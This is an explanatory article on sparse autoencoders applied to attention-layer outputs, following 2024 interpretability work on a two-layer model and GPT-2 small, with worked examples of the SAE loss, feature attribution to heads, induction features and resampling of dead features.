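# Sparse autoencoders on attention-layer outputs: from a two-layer model to GPT-2 small and beyond

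## Attention layers and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what algorithms a trained network runs. A language model's raw activations are hard to read because a single number usually reflects several unrelated things, and researchers hope the dictionary directions are easier to read. In 2023 two research groups showed that the method worked on parts of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Neither group had a result for attention layers, which move information from one word to another. In early 2024 Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda tried the method on attention layers, first in a two-layer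 model and then in all twelve layers of GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019.

### One attention layer, step by step

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer takes this vector as input and adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts it into logits, one score for each token that might come next. Each block contains an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a stack of neurons that works on each position separately. The attention layer consists of several heads running in parallel. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 attention layers, 144 in total.

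For a token at position t, a layer computes its output as follows.

1. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value vector for that position. In GPT-2 small these have 64 entries each, against 768 in the residual stream.

2. The head takes the dot product of the query at t with the key at t and at every earlier position, and divides by the square root of the vectors' length. A high score means that the query and the key match well.

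3. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. These weights, A(t,s) for each source position s, are the attention pattern.

4. The head sums the value vectors with those weights. The result is the head's z vector: z(t) = Σₛ A(t,s) v(s).

5. The layer joins the z vectors of all its heads end to end. In GPT-2 small this concatenated z has 12 × 64 = 768 entries.

6. An output matrix, W_O, maps the concatenated z to another vector of the residual stream's size, and the layer adds that vector to the residual stream.

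The first three steps determine where a head takes information from, and the last three what it passes on. Nearly all the nonlinearity is in the first three. If we freeze the attention pattern by treating the weights A(t,s) as fixed numbers, only a weighted sum and a matrix multiplication remain, so the output is linear in the value vectors.

Suppose a head puts weight 0.9 on one token with value vector (2, 0) and weight 0.1 on another with value vector (0, 10). Its z is (1.8, 1). Double the second value vector and z becomes (1.8, 2): the second token's contribution has doubled and the first token's has not moved. The same holds for any fixed direction w along which one might measure z:

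w · z(t) = Σₛ A(t,s) (w · v(s))

The sum has exactly one term for each source token and no interaction terms. A measurement on the concatenated z likewise splits exactly into one term per head. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) use both splits in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They extend the first back to the residual stream by also freezing LayerNorm, the rescaling step before each layer. Because the attention pattern is frozen, the sum doesn't explain why the head attended to those tokens. The pattern also changes with the text, so the split describes only one run of the model on one text.

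### Superposition

Individual neurons in a network are often hard to interpret because the inputs that activate a single neuron can be unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

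One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons, giving each property its own direction spread across many neurons. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so with more properties than that, some directions must overlap and the properties interfere with each other.

A two-dimensional example shows how a network could represent more properties than it has dimensions. In a plane, three unit vectors 120 degrees apart can each represent one property. If only the first property is present, the dot products with the three vectors are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero gives the correct readout, with one property present and two absent. If two properties are present, each reads as 0.5, half its true strength. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and every readout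 is zero. The scheme therefore works as long as few properties are active at once, and most properties of text are rare (for example, very few tokens are part of a DNA sequence).

Superposition is probably not the whole explanation of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues first tried to avoid polysemanticity by training models whose neurons fire very rarely, in the extreme case only one at a time. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a model that has one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive properties, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one property, the model predicts that case perfectly and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two properties, the model always splits its prediction between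 two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, which is why they chose to leave the model unchanged and decompose its activations after training.

Like a neuron, an attention head can do unrelated jobs in different texts. Several heads may also contribute to a single direction in the layer's output, in which case inspecting heads one by one won't find it.

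### The autoencoder and its loss

To build an SAE, researchers run a finished language model over a large body of text, record the activation vectors at one chosen place, and train a second network to reproduce those vectors. The language model itself stays frozen. In the version that Bricken and colleagues set out, which later work on attention follows closely, an activation vector x passes through an encoder and then a decoder:

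f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder subtracts a learned bias b_d, multiplies by a matrix W_e, adds a second bias b_e and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of f are the feature activations. Each feature i also has a direction dᵢ, a column of the decoder matrix W_d, with its length fixed at one. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation, sums them and puts the bias back. Whatever the reconstruction x̂ misses is the error term ε, so that exactly

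x = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ + b_d + ε

The number of features in an SAE, called its width, is normally much larger than the number of entries in x. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still gives this encoder-decoder form as the standard definition.

With so many directions available, a good reconstruction alone would be easy and uninformative. The training loss therefore has two parts, averaged over the recorded vectors:

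loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the total activation, weighted by the coefficient λ. The L1 penalty is a workable substitute for penalising the number of active features, a count that gives gradient descent no signal because it does not change under small adjustments. Later designs called TopK, gated and JumpReLU SAEs handle sparsity differently. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the directions did not have a fixed length, the SAE could reduce the penalty by making them longer and its activations smaller.

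This example is small enough to work by hand. It uses the three directions from the plane above: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder's rows are the same three directions, every entry of b_e is −0.1, and b_d = (1, 1). The activation to reconstruct is x = (3, 1.1).

Subtracting b_d gives (2, 0.1). The dot products with the three directions are 2, about −0.91 and about −1.09. After adding −0.1 and applying ReLU, the feature activations are 1.9, 0 and 0. The decoder returns 1.9 × (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2.9, 1). The error term is (0.1, 0.1), with a squared length of 0.02. With λ = 0.2 the penalty is 0.38 and the total loss is 0.40.

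Activations of about 2.06 on the first feature and 0.12 on the second reproduce x perfectly, but their penalty is about 0.43, so the sparser, slightly wrong answer has the lower loss. With λ reduced to 0.02, the exact answer has the lower loss (0.043, against 0.058 for the sparse one). The example also shows a known side effect of the L1 penalty, which shrinks every active feature a little below the value that would fit best. An activation of 2 on the first feature would reconstruct x better than 1.9, but at λ = 0.2 it gives a higher loss, 0.41.

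This loss does not depend on the language model's predictions or on whether a person can make sense of a feature. That is a weakness, because an SAE can learn regularities of the text that the model never uses. It is also useful for testing, because if removing a feature changes the model's predictions as its description suggests, the training procedure cannot have built in that agreement.

### L0, loss recovered and dead features

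L0 is the average number of features active on one token. In the example above, L0 is 1 and the width is 3. A low L0 makes each activation easy to inspect but usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

Researchers disagree about how low L0 should be. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty, they saw a smooth trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy, with no bend in the curve. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue against treating L0 as a free choice. They claim that an SAE mixes correlated features to improve its reconstruction when L0 is too low, and falls into degenerate solutions that also mix features when L0 is too high. If they are right, a smooth curve is poor evidence that every point on it is equally good, because reconstruction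 accuracy doesn't show whether the features are mixed.

Loss recovered measures how well the language model still works when it has to run on the reconstructions. The loss in question is now the language model's own, its cross-entropy on the next token, which is lower when the model gives the correct token a higher probability. Researchers measure it three times: with the model untouched, with the chosen activation set to zero, and with the SAE's reconstruction spliced in, meaning that it replaces the activation during the forward pass. Then

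loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 3.00, zeroing the layer raises it to 4.00, and splicing in the SAE raises it to 3.21. The loss recovered is then 79%. A perfect SAE scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%. The percentage tends to overstate an SAE's quality, since zeroing a whole layer may be an especially bad baseline.

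A dead feature never fires, or almost never, so it takes up room in the dictionary and explains nothing. Both the threshold and the reported counts vary a good deal between papers, so comparing dead-feature rates requires checking what each paper counted. Bricken and colleagues call a feature dead if it is active on none of 100 million sample tokens. They also found a group of "ultralow density" features, which fire on fewer than one token in a million and almost never make sense to a human reader. Neel Nanda, who replicated their work on another one-layer model, reported no dead features, but more than half of his features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of those had almost the same encoder direction.

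The Anthropic team responded by resampling features at four points during training. Each time, they took the features that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps and pointed each one toward an input that the SAE was reconstructing badly. They also gave each feature small encoder weights, so that at first it would fire only weakly and only on similar inputs. Resampling produced more usable features and a lower loss, though it caused spikes in the loss during training.

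### What the 2023 work found

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer whose MLP has 512 neurons, about the simplest language model that nobody could yet explain. They recorded the activations of those neurons on web text, code and other documents, and trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of these activation vectors. Most of their analysis concerns one SAE with 4,096 features.

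That SAE recovered 79% of the loss. About 11% of its features were either dead (168) or in the ultralow-density group (292). The widest SAE, with 131,072 features and the same penalty coefficient, recovered 94.5%. The team advised treating these figures with considerable caution, partly because they expect a long tail of rare features, so that each further point of loss recovered would require more and more features.

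There is better evidence that the features mean something than that they are complete. One feature fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the feature makes the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron is equivalent to it. An SAE trained on a second model, identical except for its random starting weights, contained a similar feature, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91.

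To assess features in general, an annotator scored samples for interpretability on a scale up to 14, without knowing which came from neurons and which from SAE features. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not even guess at an interpretation. He was one of the paper's authors and the sample covered only 162 features and neurons, but the gap is too wide for these limitations to explain. The automated scores deserve more suspicion. The team had the language model Claude write a description of each feature and then predict the feature's activations from the description. Real features scored higher than neurons, but features from a control model with shuffled weights had an even higher median, because so many of them fired on one particular token and were trivial to describe.

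Cunningham and colleagues worked on the residual stream in the same year, in two somewhat larger models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Their features also scored as more interpretable than the alternatives they tried, though the advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last. Reconstruction was the weak point. When they replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose from 25 to 40, an increase of about 0.47 in the loss. They gave no figure for zeroing the same activations, so this result can't be compared with the 79%. Their method did less well on MLPs. In some dictionaries with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half of the features were active enough to analyse, leaving fewer usable features than neurons.

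### Why attention was an open case

Cunningham and colleagues left the computations of attention heads to future work. Bricken and colleagues included "Attentional Superposition?" in their list of open questions. They wrote that many of the reasons to expect superposition in MLPs also apply to attention, but that no clear example had been found yet.

There were two reasons to think attention might be harder than MLPs. First, an MLP neuron's activation depends only on the residual stream at its own position, while a z vector blends value vectors from many positions. Explaining a feature therefore requires describing both when it fires and which earlier tokens the information came from. Second, W_O maps every head's z into the same space and the layer adds the results together, so the final output doesn't show which head supplied what. Training a separate SAE on each head would keep the heads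 apart, but would miss any direction that several heads build jointly. Kissane and colleagues give this as their reason for training on the concatenated z of a whole layer.

The individual entries of z are also less promising as units than neurons. Each neuron has its own activation function, which gives some reason to expect that it means something by itself. The entries of z have no such function, and one could rotate the axes inside a head and adjust its value and output matrices to match without changing anything the model does.

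Attention features are easier to trace to their inputs than MLP features, though. With the attention pattern frozen, a feature's activation on z before the autoencoder's ReLU is a sum over heads and source tokens, apart from bias terms. A feature on an MLP's activations can't be divided exactly among its causes in this way, because the MLP's input first passes through a nonlinear activation function.

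## January 2024: the two-layer model

Kissane and colleagues first tried the method on GELU-2L, a two-layer transformer that Neel Nanda had trained for interpretability research. The work began as a two-week sprint in a training programme for AI safety researchers. The team studied the model's last attention layer, which is layer 1 when counting from zero. Its eight heads are labelled 1.0 to 1.7. Each head's z vector has 64 entries, so the concatenated z has 512. Only one MLP and the conversion into logits come after this layer, so its effect on predictions is fairly easy to follow.

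### Why the concatenated z

An SAE on the residual stream, like those of Cunningham and colleagues, would not have isolated the attention layer's contribution, because a feature found there could come from the token embeddings, the first MLP or either attention layer.

The attention layer's output, after W_O, contains only what the layer adds to the residual stream. Since W_O is a linear map, the team expected an SAE trained there to find the same features, and regarded the choice between z and the output as a technicality. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because W_O stretches some directions and shrinks others. A reconstruction error that is small in z may therefore be large after W_O, and the two SAEs could learn somewhat different dictionaries. The team chose z because each head has its own block of 64 entries there, so a feature's weights show which heads it involves.

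Because the autoencoder was trained on the whole layer rather than on one head at a time, it could also learn features that several heads produce together. One of the three features the team studied most closely was of this kind.

### Training and first results

The SAE had 16,384 features, 32 for each entry of the concatenated z. The team trained it on 2 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% code, with an L1 coefficient of 2. They shuffled the activations so that no training step used a run of closely related vectors, and four times during training they re-initialised features that almost never fired. Training took one night on a single GPU, and they did little tuning.

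The resulting L0 was about 12, and splicing in the reconstructions recovered about 87% of the loss. About 24% of the features (some 3,900) were dead.

The 87% isn't directly comparable to the 79% that Bricken and colleagues had reported for their MLP, because the first figure uses zeroing an attention layer as its baseline and the second uses zeroing an MLP in a different model. Kissane and colleagues warn against such comparisons and recommend that researchers also record the raw losses. The dead-feature rates aren't comparable either. In their later evaluation, Kissane and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it never fired in 100,000 inputs, a much smaller sample than Bricken and colleagues used.

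To see whether the features meant anything, the team went through the first 50, which are as good as a random sample because an SAE's features come in no particular order. Of these, 38 were live, and the team judged about 31 of those (82%) interpretable. For the June 2024 paper, two of its authors together rated 30 randomly chosen live features from the same SAE and accepted 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 65% to 94%. They accepted a feature only if all 20 of its strongest examples fit one clear pattern and examples from lower activation levels fit it too. That is a fairly strict standard, but the raters had built the SAE, and they gave no matching score for the raw entries of z. The percentage is evidence that most live features look meaningful, but it doesn't measure how much the SAE improved on the original activations.

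### Tracing a feature to heads and tokens

The linear split of an attention layer's output becomes a practical tool once an SAE supplies the direction to measure. Take one feature and let w be its row of the encoder matrix. Cut w into eight slices of 64 entries, w₁ to w₈, to match the eight heads. Before the ReLU, the feature's value at position t is

pre(t) = Σₕ wₕ · zₕ(t) + c

where the constant c collects the bias terms. The term wₕ · zₕ(t) is the contribution of head h. Kissane and colleagues call this direct feature attribution (DFA) by head, after an older technique that splits a logit in the same way. Each head's contribution splits again by source token:

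wₕ · zₕ(t) = Σₛ Aₕ(t,s) (wₕ · vₕ(s))

Summing the terms for one source token s over all heads gives DFA by source position. The split still holds after the ReLU when a feature is active, because its activation then equals its pre-ReLU value.

A second method uses only the decoder. Cut the feature's direction d into eight slices in the same way and compare their lengths:

share of head k = ‖dₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dⱼ‖

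This is weight-based head attribution. The shares add up to one, and no text is necessary to compute them.

Suppose a layer has two heads with two entries each, and a feature has encoder slices w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). The text so far contains two source tokens, P and Q.

- Head 1 puts weight 0.9 on P, with value vector (4, 1), and 0.1 on Q, with value vector (1, 3). Its contribution is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7.
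- Head 2 puts weight 0.5 on each token. Its value vectors are (2, 0.4) for P and (1, 0.2) for Q, so its contribution is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3.

The two contributions sum to 4.0, so with c = −0.5 the feature's activation is 3.5. Source token P contributes 3.6 + 0.2 = 3.8 and source token Q contributes 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The feature is active almost entirely because head 1 copied something from P.

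Now suppose the decoder direction is (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6). Its slices have lengths 0.8 and 0.6, so weight-based attribution gives head 1 a share of 57% and head 2 a share of 43%. On this text, DFA gives 92.5% and 7.5%. The methods differ because the decoder weights are the same for every text and don't reflect the size of each head's z. DFA is exact, but its result applies only to this text.

To summarise DFA over many texts, the team squared each head's contributions, added them up, and divided by the same sum over all heads. They call the result the fraction of variance explained. Squaring increases the largest contributor's share, so head 1's 92.5% in the example becomes 99.3%. If two heads always contributed in the same proportion, 94% would mean the larger one supplied about 80% of the unsquared sum. A high percentage therefore identifies the main head reliably but understates the other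 heads' contributions.

### "board" is next by induction

Induction here means predicting B after A because "A B" occurred earlier in the text. If a document has already mentioned a "motherboard", which the model reads as two tokens, "board" is a good guess after the next "mother". Some attention heads, called induction heads, specialise in this. At the second A, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first A and raises that token's logit.

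One feature of the GELU-2L SAE seemed to represent a single case of induction. It fired on the second occurrence of a token whose first occurrence came just before "board". The team knew of no induction features in SAEs trained on MLPs and suspected that such features are unique to attention. They used this one to test in detail whether an SAE feature matches its description.

Kissane and colleagues first wrote a simple program to flag every position where "board" would come next by induction, and compared its output with the feature's activations. The two agreed closely at high activations, but at low activations the feature often fired where the program had flagged nothing. They offer several explanations for these false positives. Some were loose cases of induction that the program was too crude to catch. The dictionary may also be too small, so that properties without a feature of their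 own show up as weak mixtures of other features. The superposition hypothesis also predicts some interference at low activations. They did not determine how much each of these contributes. Although the weak false positives are frequent, they matter less because most of the feature's total activation came from genuine "board" cases.

The team also found 68 places in a million tokens where the program flagged "board" but the feature did not fire. After reading them, they concluded that "board" was clearly the wrong prediction, often because induction favored a different token even more strongly. They knew the feature had not fired when they judged this, so it is weaker evidence than the rest. Over the same number of tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the program's yes-or-no output was only 0.50.

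Two tests ruled out other descriptions of the feature. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, it fired only where "board" came next, so it does not represent induction in general. Nor does it represent every confident prediction of "board". In a sentence about a student running her fingernails on a "chalk", the model confidently predicts "board" without any earlier example, but the feature stayed off. Adding an earlier mention of a chalkboard to the sentence made it fire.

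The ablation result is stronger evidence because the SAE's training never involved the model's predictions. The team spliced in the SAE, set this feature to zero wherever it was active in 10 million tokens, and recorded how the loss changed at each token. Of the total increase in loss, 82% fell on tokens where "board" was the correct next token. The feature can affect the output directly, through its contribution to the logits, or through the MLP that follows. Removing it from the direct route raised the loss more often and by larger amounts than removing it from the MLP route. Tokens where "board" came next accounted for 84% of the increase on the direct route and 55% on the MLP route. The team did not work out what the MLP does with the feature.

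DFA then traced the feature mainly to head 1.6, which explained 94% of the variance. A separate test on repeated random tokens confirmed that this is an induction head. By source position, earlier "board" tokens explained most of the variance, and over 99.9% of it when the feature's activation was above 5. Head 1.6 also attended mostly to "board" tokens when the feature was active. These results fit a head that copies an earlier "board" forward.

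DFA cannot explain why head 1.6 attends to the right place. The team therefore took a text with a repeated "motherboard" and changed the first occurrence to "chalkboard", so that "mother" no longer appeared earlier in the text. They then copied activations between the runs on the two versions, in both directions, and checked the effect on the feature. The output of head 0.2 at the first "board" was necessary for the feature to activate. Head 0.2 mostly attends to the previous token, so it can mark that "board" as having come after "mother". At the second "mother", head 1.6 can then match the current token against that mark. This is the standard account of induction, although the team ran out of time to trace the whole circuit.

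### Questions with "Which" and texts about pets

The second case study was a feature that fires inside questions beginning with "Which". The team calls it a local context feature because it stays active over a stretch of text with a clear end, here the question mark. It helps close the question by raising the logits of question-mark tokens. A crude program that flagged the ten tokens after each "Which", stopping at punctuation, again agreed with the feature at high activations. In the middle range, every false positive occurred because the program missed a question with a lower-case "which".

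Unlike the "board" feature, this one had no single main source. Three heads each explained more than 10% of the variance, and all three mainly moved information from "Which" tokens. Across all heads, these tokens explained over half the variance, and over 95% when the activation was above 2. The heads' attention patterns differed in one text with two "Which" tokens, where head 1.7 attended mostly to the more recent one and head 1.3 attended about equally to both. Head 1.5 was important according to DFA but not according to the decoder weights, which the team called a weird anomaly and left unexplained.

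They traced this feature one step further back with a second SAE, which Nanda had trained on the output of the first MLP. They copied activations between a text that triggers the "Which" feature and one that does not, and found that the first MLP's output mattered much more than the first attention layer's, especially at the "Which" token. One feature of the MLP's SAE stood out there, and it activated most strongly on "Which" tokens. The team took this as an early sign that researchers could trace a computation from feature to feature.

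The last case study was a feature for text about pets, which the team calls a high-level context feature. It can stay active for almost an entire document, without an end marker, and it raises the logits of words such as "dog" and "canine". It sounds more abstract than the "board" feature, but its mechanism is no more complex. Head 1.1 attends heavily to earlier pet-related words and moves information from them to the current position. At activations above 2, words on a hand-made list of pet terms explained over 90% of the variance. A single head can easily track a topic because attention takes a weighted average over earlier tokens.

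### Does one feature live in several heads?

The "Which" feature is relevant to attention head superposition, an idea from 2023. If MLPs represent more features than they have neurons, attention layers might perform more jobs than they have heads, with each job spread over several heads and each head taking part in several jobs.

Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan proposed the idea of superposition in attention heads in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), using a toy model. They trained small one-layer transformers on sequences that followed set rules. For example, if 0 occurred earlier, a current token of 1 is followed by 4, and a current token of 2 is followed by 5. A head that attends to the 0 passes on the same information in both cases, so it cannot by itself produce 4 in one and 5 in the other. When there were more such rules than heads, the trained models spread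 each rule over at least two heads, which the researchers interpreted as superposition.

Two months later, Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah reported a simpler explanation in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023). They showed that two heads can follow many of these rules without error. One head attends to the current token and always raises the answer that would be right if a 0 had occurred. If there is a 0, the other head attends to it and adds nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and cancels the first head's output, so together the two heads compute an "if". The trained models did not divide the work this neatly, but the existence of this solution weakened the argument that the task had forced too many jobs into too few heads. The three were no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word.

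Greenspan and Wynroe tried to construct a better case in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* (OV refers to a head's value and output matrices). In their task, the correct answer depends on a pair of earlier tokens, each drawn from the numbers 1 to 4. Of the two trained heads that solved it, one attended to a 2 if there was one, otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1, and the other used the reverse order. Each head raised the logits of several answers, but only the correct answer's logit was raised by both. If the text contained a 3 and a 4, for instance, one head raised the logits of answers that involve a 3 and the other raised those of answers that involve a 4.

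The preference order also means that the first head attends to a 3 only when the text contains no 2, so in that case it need not support any answer that involves a 2. The mechanism is elegant, but it has much the same weakness as Anthropic's example. A single head can solve the task if its vectors have at least four entries. One of the two later agreed that they had used "superposition" loosely and that interference between heads is not enough to establish it.

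The clearest toy example of superposition over attention heads came out in the same month as the GELU-2L results. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn, Olah and Conerly generated data with five artificial heads and trained a model to compress them into two. The model spread the five over the two in a regular geometric arrangement that closely resembled those in earlier toy models of superposition in neurons. This shows that superposition over heads is possible, but the setup made it easier than in a language model, because the toy model was given the five attention patterns and could combine them freely, while a real head has to compute one pattern from its own queries and keys. The effect also mostly disappeared when the artificial heads moved information in many directions rather than a few.

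Evidence from real models was scarce. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda began *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how models recall facts, hoping to find real examples. They often saw several heads that seemed to do the same thing on some kinds of text, but left the search for clear examples to future work.

"Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs" does not call the "Which" feature an instance of attention head superposition. The three heads have different attention patterns, so they must select their source tokens differently. One might attend to the first token of the sentence and another to the token after the last question mark, and both would land on "Which" by coincidence. The SAE would then have merged several slightly different features into one. However, all three heads do move information from "Which" tokens, and it may not matter much which of those tokens they choose.

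The team also found the term poorly defined. It could mean that several heads do the same thing and their outputs add up, or that the heads together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. It also isn't obvious why a model would use several heads where one would do. They suggested redundancy as a possible reason. If every head has many roles, any one of them may misfire because of another role, but heads with different sets of roles are unlikely to all misfire at once. A single head may also lack room, since it can write to only a small part of the residual stream.

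Later work has made the general idea more credible without settling this case. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite SAE features that draw on several heads as evidence for superposition, provided that each SAE feature really is a single unit. They also trained a replacement for attention layers made of thousands of very small heads, and about 25% of these corresponded to several of the original heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained dictionaries in which each feature has its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns, then restricted every feature to one head. At the same reconstruction error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and it more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. They described this as a moderate update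 towards the superposition hypothesis. Their result is better evidence than a single feature like "Which" because it comes from comparing whole dictionaries that could combine heads with ones that could not.

### Hundreds of induction features

If there is a feature for "board", there may be similar ones for other tokens. Kissane and colleagues searched for them automatically in two steps.

They first selected the 586 features whose weight-based attribution to head 1.6 was at least 60%. For each feature, they found the token whose logit it raised most and took 200 random texts containing that token. An induction feature for "board" should fire just before "board" if the same word preceded "board" earlier in the text, and stay off otherwise. A feature passed if it fired in more than 60% of the places where it should.

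Of the 586 candidates, 450 passed, compared with only 3 of 500 control features that had less than 10% attribution to head 1.6. This difference is evidence for both the induction features and the weight-based method, since a calculation on the decoder weights alone predicted how most of the selected features would behave on real text.

They estimate that this family makes up about 5% of the SAE's live features, which matches the 586 candidates. The 450 that passed are about 3.6%. They describe the search as a crude proof of concept with many false positives and false negatives. The search left out features with attribution between 10% and 60%, so it may have missed some that depend on head 1.4, which also showed partial induction behaviour. It also didn't use DFA to confirm that the information came from the earlier copy of the predicted token.

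GELU-2L has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, any of which could come next by induction. With one feature for each, this family alone would need at least 50,000 features, three times the width of the whole SAE. The 450 that passed cover less than 1% of the vocabulary. If ten families had one feature per token, a single layer would need half a million features. Each feature takes memory and computation to train, and features for rare tokens also need a lot of text before they fire often enough to be learned. The team concluded that extracting every feature this way might be impractical in larger models.

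The missing features may not matter much for average reconstruction, because most tokens are rare, and the SAE recovered 87% of the loss without them. They matter more for a complete description of the layer. It also seems awkward to describe induction through thousands of separate features when one head does most of it with a single set of matrices. The dictionary has features for the particular tokens the head can copy, but no feature for copying in general.

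Later studies suggest that other SAEs show the same pattern. Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on attention outputs and also found induction features. In their other dictionaries, induction features formed tight groups that used nearly the same mixture of heads, which is consistent with each group being a single copying mechanism that the dictionary had split into several features. He and colleagues trained small heads to imitate the attention layers of Pythia-160M. Some of these heads performed induction only for the token "you" or only for "ve", while others covered broader classes such as last names or abbreviations. A dictionary may therefore not need an entry for every token, if broader entries can replace many narrow ones.

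### What else depends on head 1.6

The team also tested whether head 1.6 did anything besides induction. They replaced its output with its average value on 5,120 random texts, and 443 of the 450 induction features switched off. They then examined three other features that they linked to the head, all concerning computer code. At most 4% of the samples for any of these features passed the induction test. On the tokens where each feature was active, the team compared the model's normal loss with its loss after ablating head 1.6 or, as a control, head 1.0.

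| What the feature predicts | Normal loss | Head 1.6 ablated | Head 1.0 ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific punctuation in code | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Underscores, mainly in variable names | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Variable names in code | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.26 |

Ablating head 1.6 nearly tripled the loss where the variable-name feature was active, while ablating the control head left it unchanged. The team concluded that head 1.6 is polysemantic, with code completion as a role separate from induction. Because the ablation removed everything the head contributes, the result shows that the model relies on the head at those positions, but not that it relies on these particular features. The separation from induction is also less clear for variable names than for punctuation, because programs often repeat variable names and a test for exact repeated pairs would miss looser copying.

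## February 2024: GPT-2 small, layer by layer

GELU-2L is tiny, and Nanda had trained it to be easy to study, so success on its last attention layer was weak evidence about ordinary language models. GPT-2 small was a good next test because interpretability researchers had already worked out what several of its heads do. In February 2024 the team released an SAE for each of GPT-2 small's twelve attention layers, with a short interim report, *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024).

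### Changes to the training recipe

The team kept to 32 features for each of the 768 entries of the concatenated z, for a width of 24,576, but doubled the width to 49,152 in layers 5 and 7. They replaced the earlier mixture of web text and code with OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages modelled on OpenAI's training data for GPT-2. They fed the model this text in sequences of 128 tokens and again shuffled the activations before training. Each SAE took one night to train on a single A100 GPU, according to the June 2024 paper by Kissane and colleagues.

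The team also adjusted the L1 coefficient from layer to layer. It is 1.0 for layer 2, and Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, lists 0.9 for layer 3 and 1.3 for layer 10. These are small adjustments, and the team said they had not done much differently from the two-layer model. The two changes they named to the training procedure itself were a new way of reviving dead features and a learning rate that starts low again after each revival.

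### Resampling step by step

For the two-layer model, the team had assigned new random weights every 50,000 steps to features that almost never fired. In *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs*, they describe this method and say they expected Anthropic's resampling scheme to give cleaner results. A random direction is unrelated to what the SAE fails to reconstruct, so a feature reset to one may well die again.

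For GPT-2 small they mostly followed the scheme of Bricken and colleagues, which bases the new directions on inputs where the SAE's loss is high. The released settings specify four rounds, 25,000 steps apart. One round of the original scheme works as follows.

1. Find every feature that has not fired in the last 12,500 training steps.

2. Run the SAE on 819,200 randomly chosen activation vectors and record its loss on each.

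3. Give each vector a chance of selection proportional to the square of its loss. If there were only three vectors, with losses of 1, 2 and 3, their chances would be 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14, so the worst reconstruction would come up 64% of the time.

4. For each dead feature, draw one vector by these chances, scale it to length one, and make it the feature's new decoder direction.

5. Point the feature's encoder row the same way, but give it only a fifth of the average length of the live features' encoder rows. Set its encoder bias to zero.

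6. Clear the optimizer's memory for the changed weights. The optimizer, Adam, steers each update by running averages of past gradients, and averages left over from the old weights would distort the first updates to the new ones.

The encoder row in step 5 is short, so the feature disturbs the rest of the SAE very little at first, while training adjusts it.

The names of the released files suggest that the team used a looser test in step 1, resampling features that fired on fewer than one input in a million (one in 100,000 for layer 10) instead of waiting for them to stop firing completely. After each round of resampling, they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its normal value and raised it back over the next 1,000 steps.

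The evidence for this warm-up is anecdotal. Joseph Bloom, who trained SAEs on the same model's residual stream at about the same time, reports in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) that Conmy had found a warm-up at the start of training kept alive some features that otherwise died early. Bloom also saw a fairly large improvement, but he had not run a controlled comparison.

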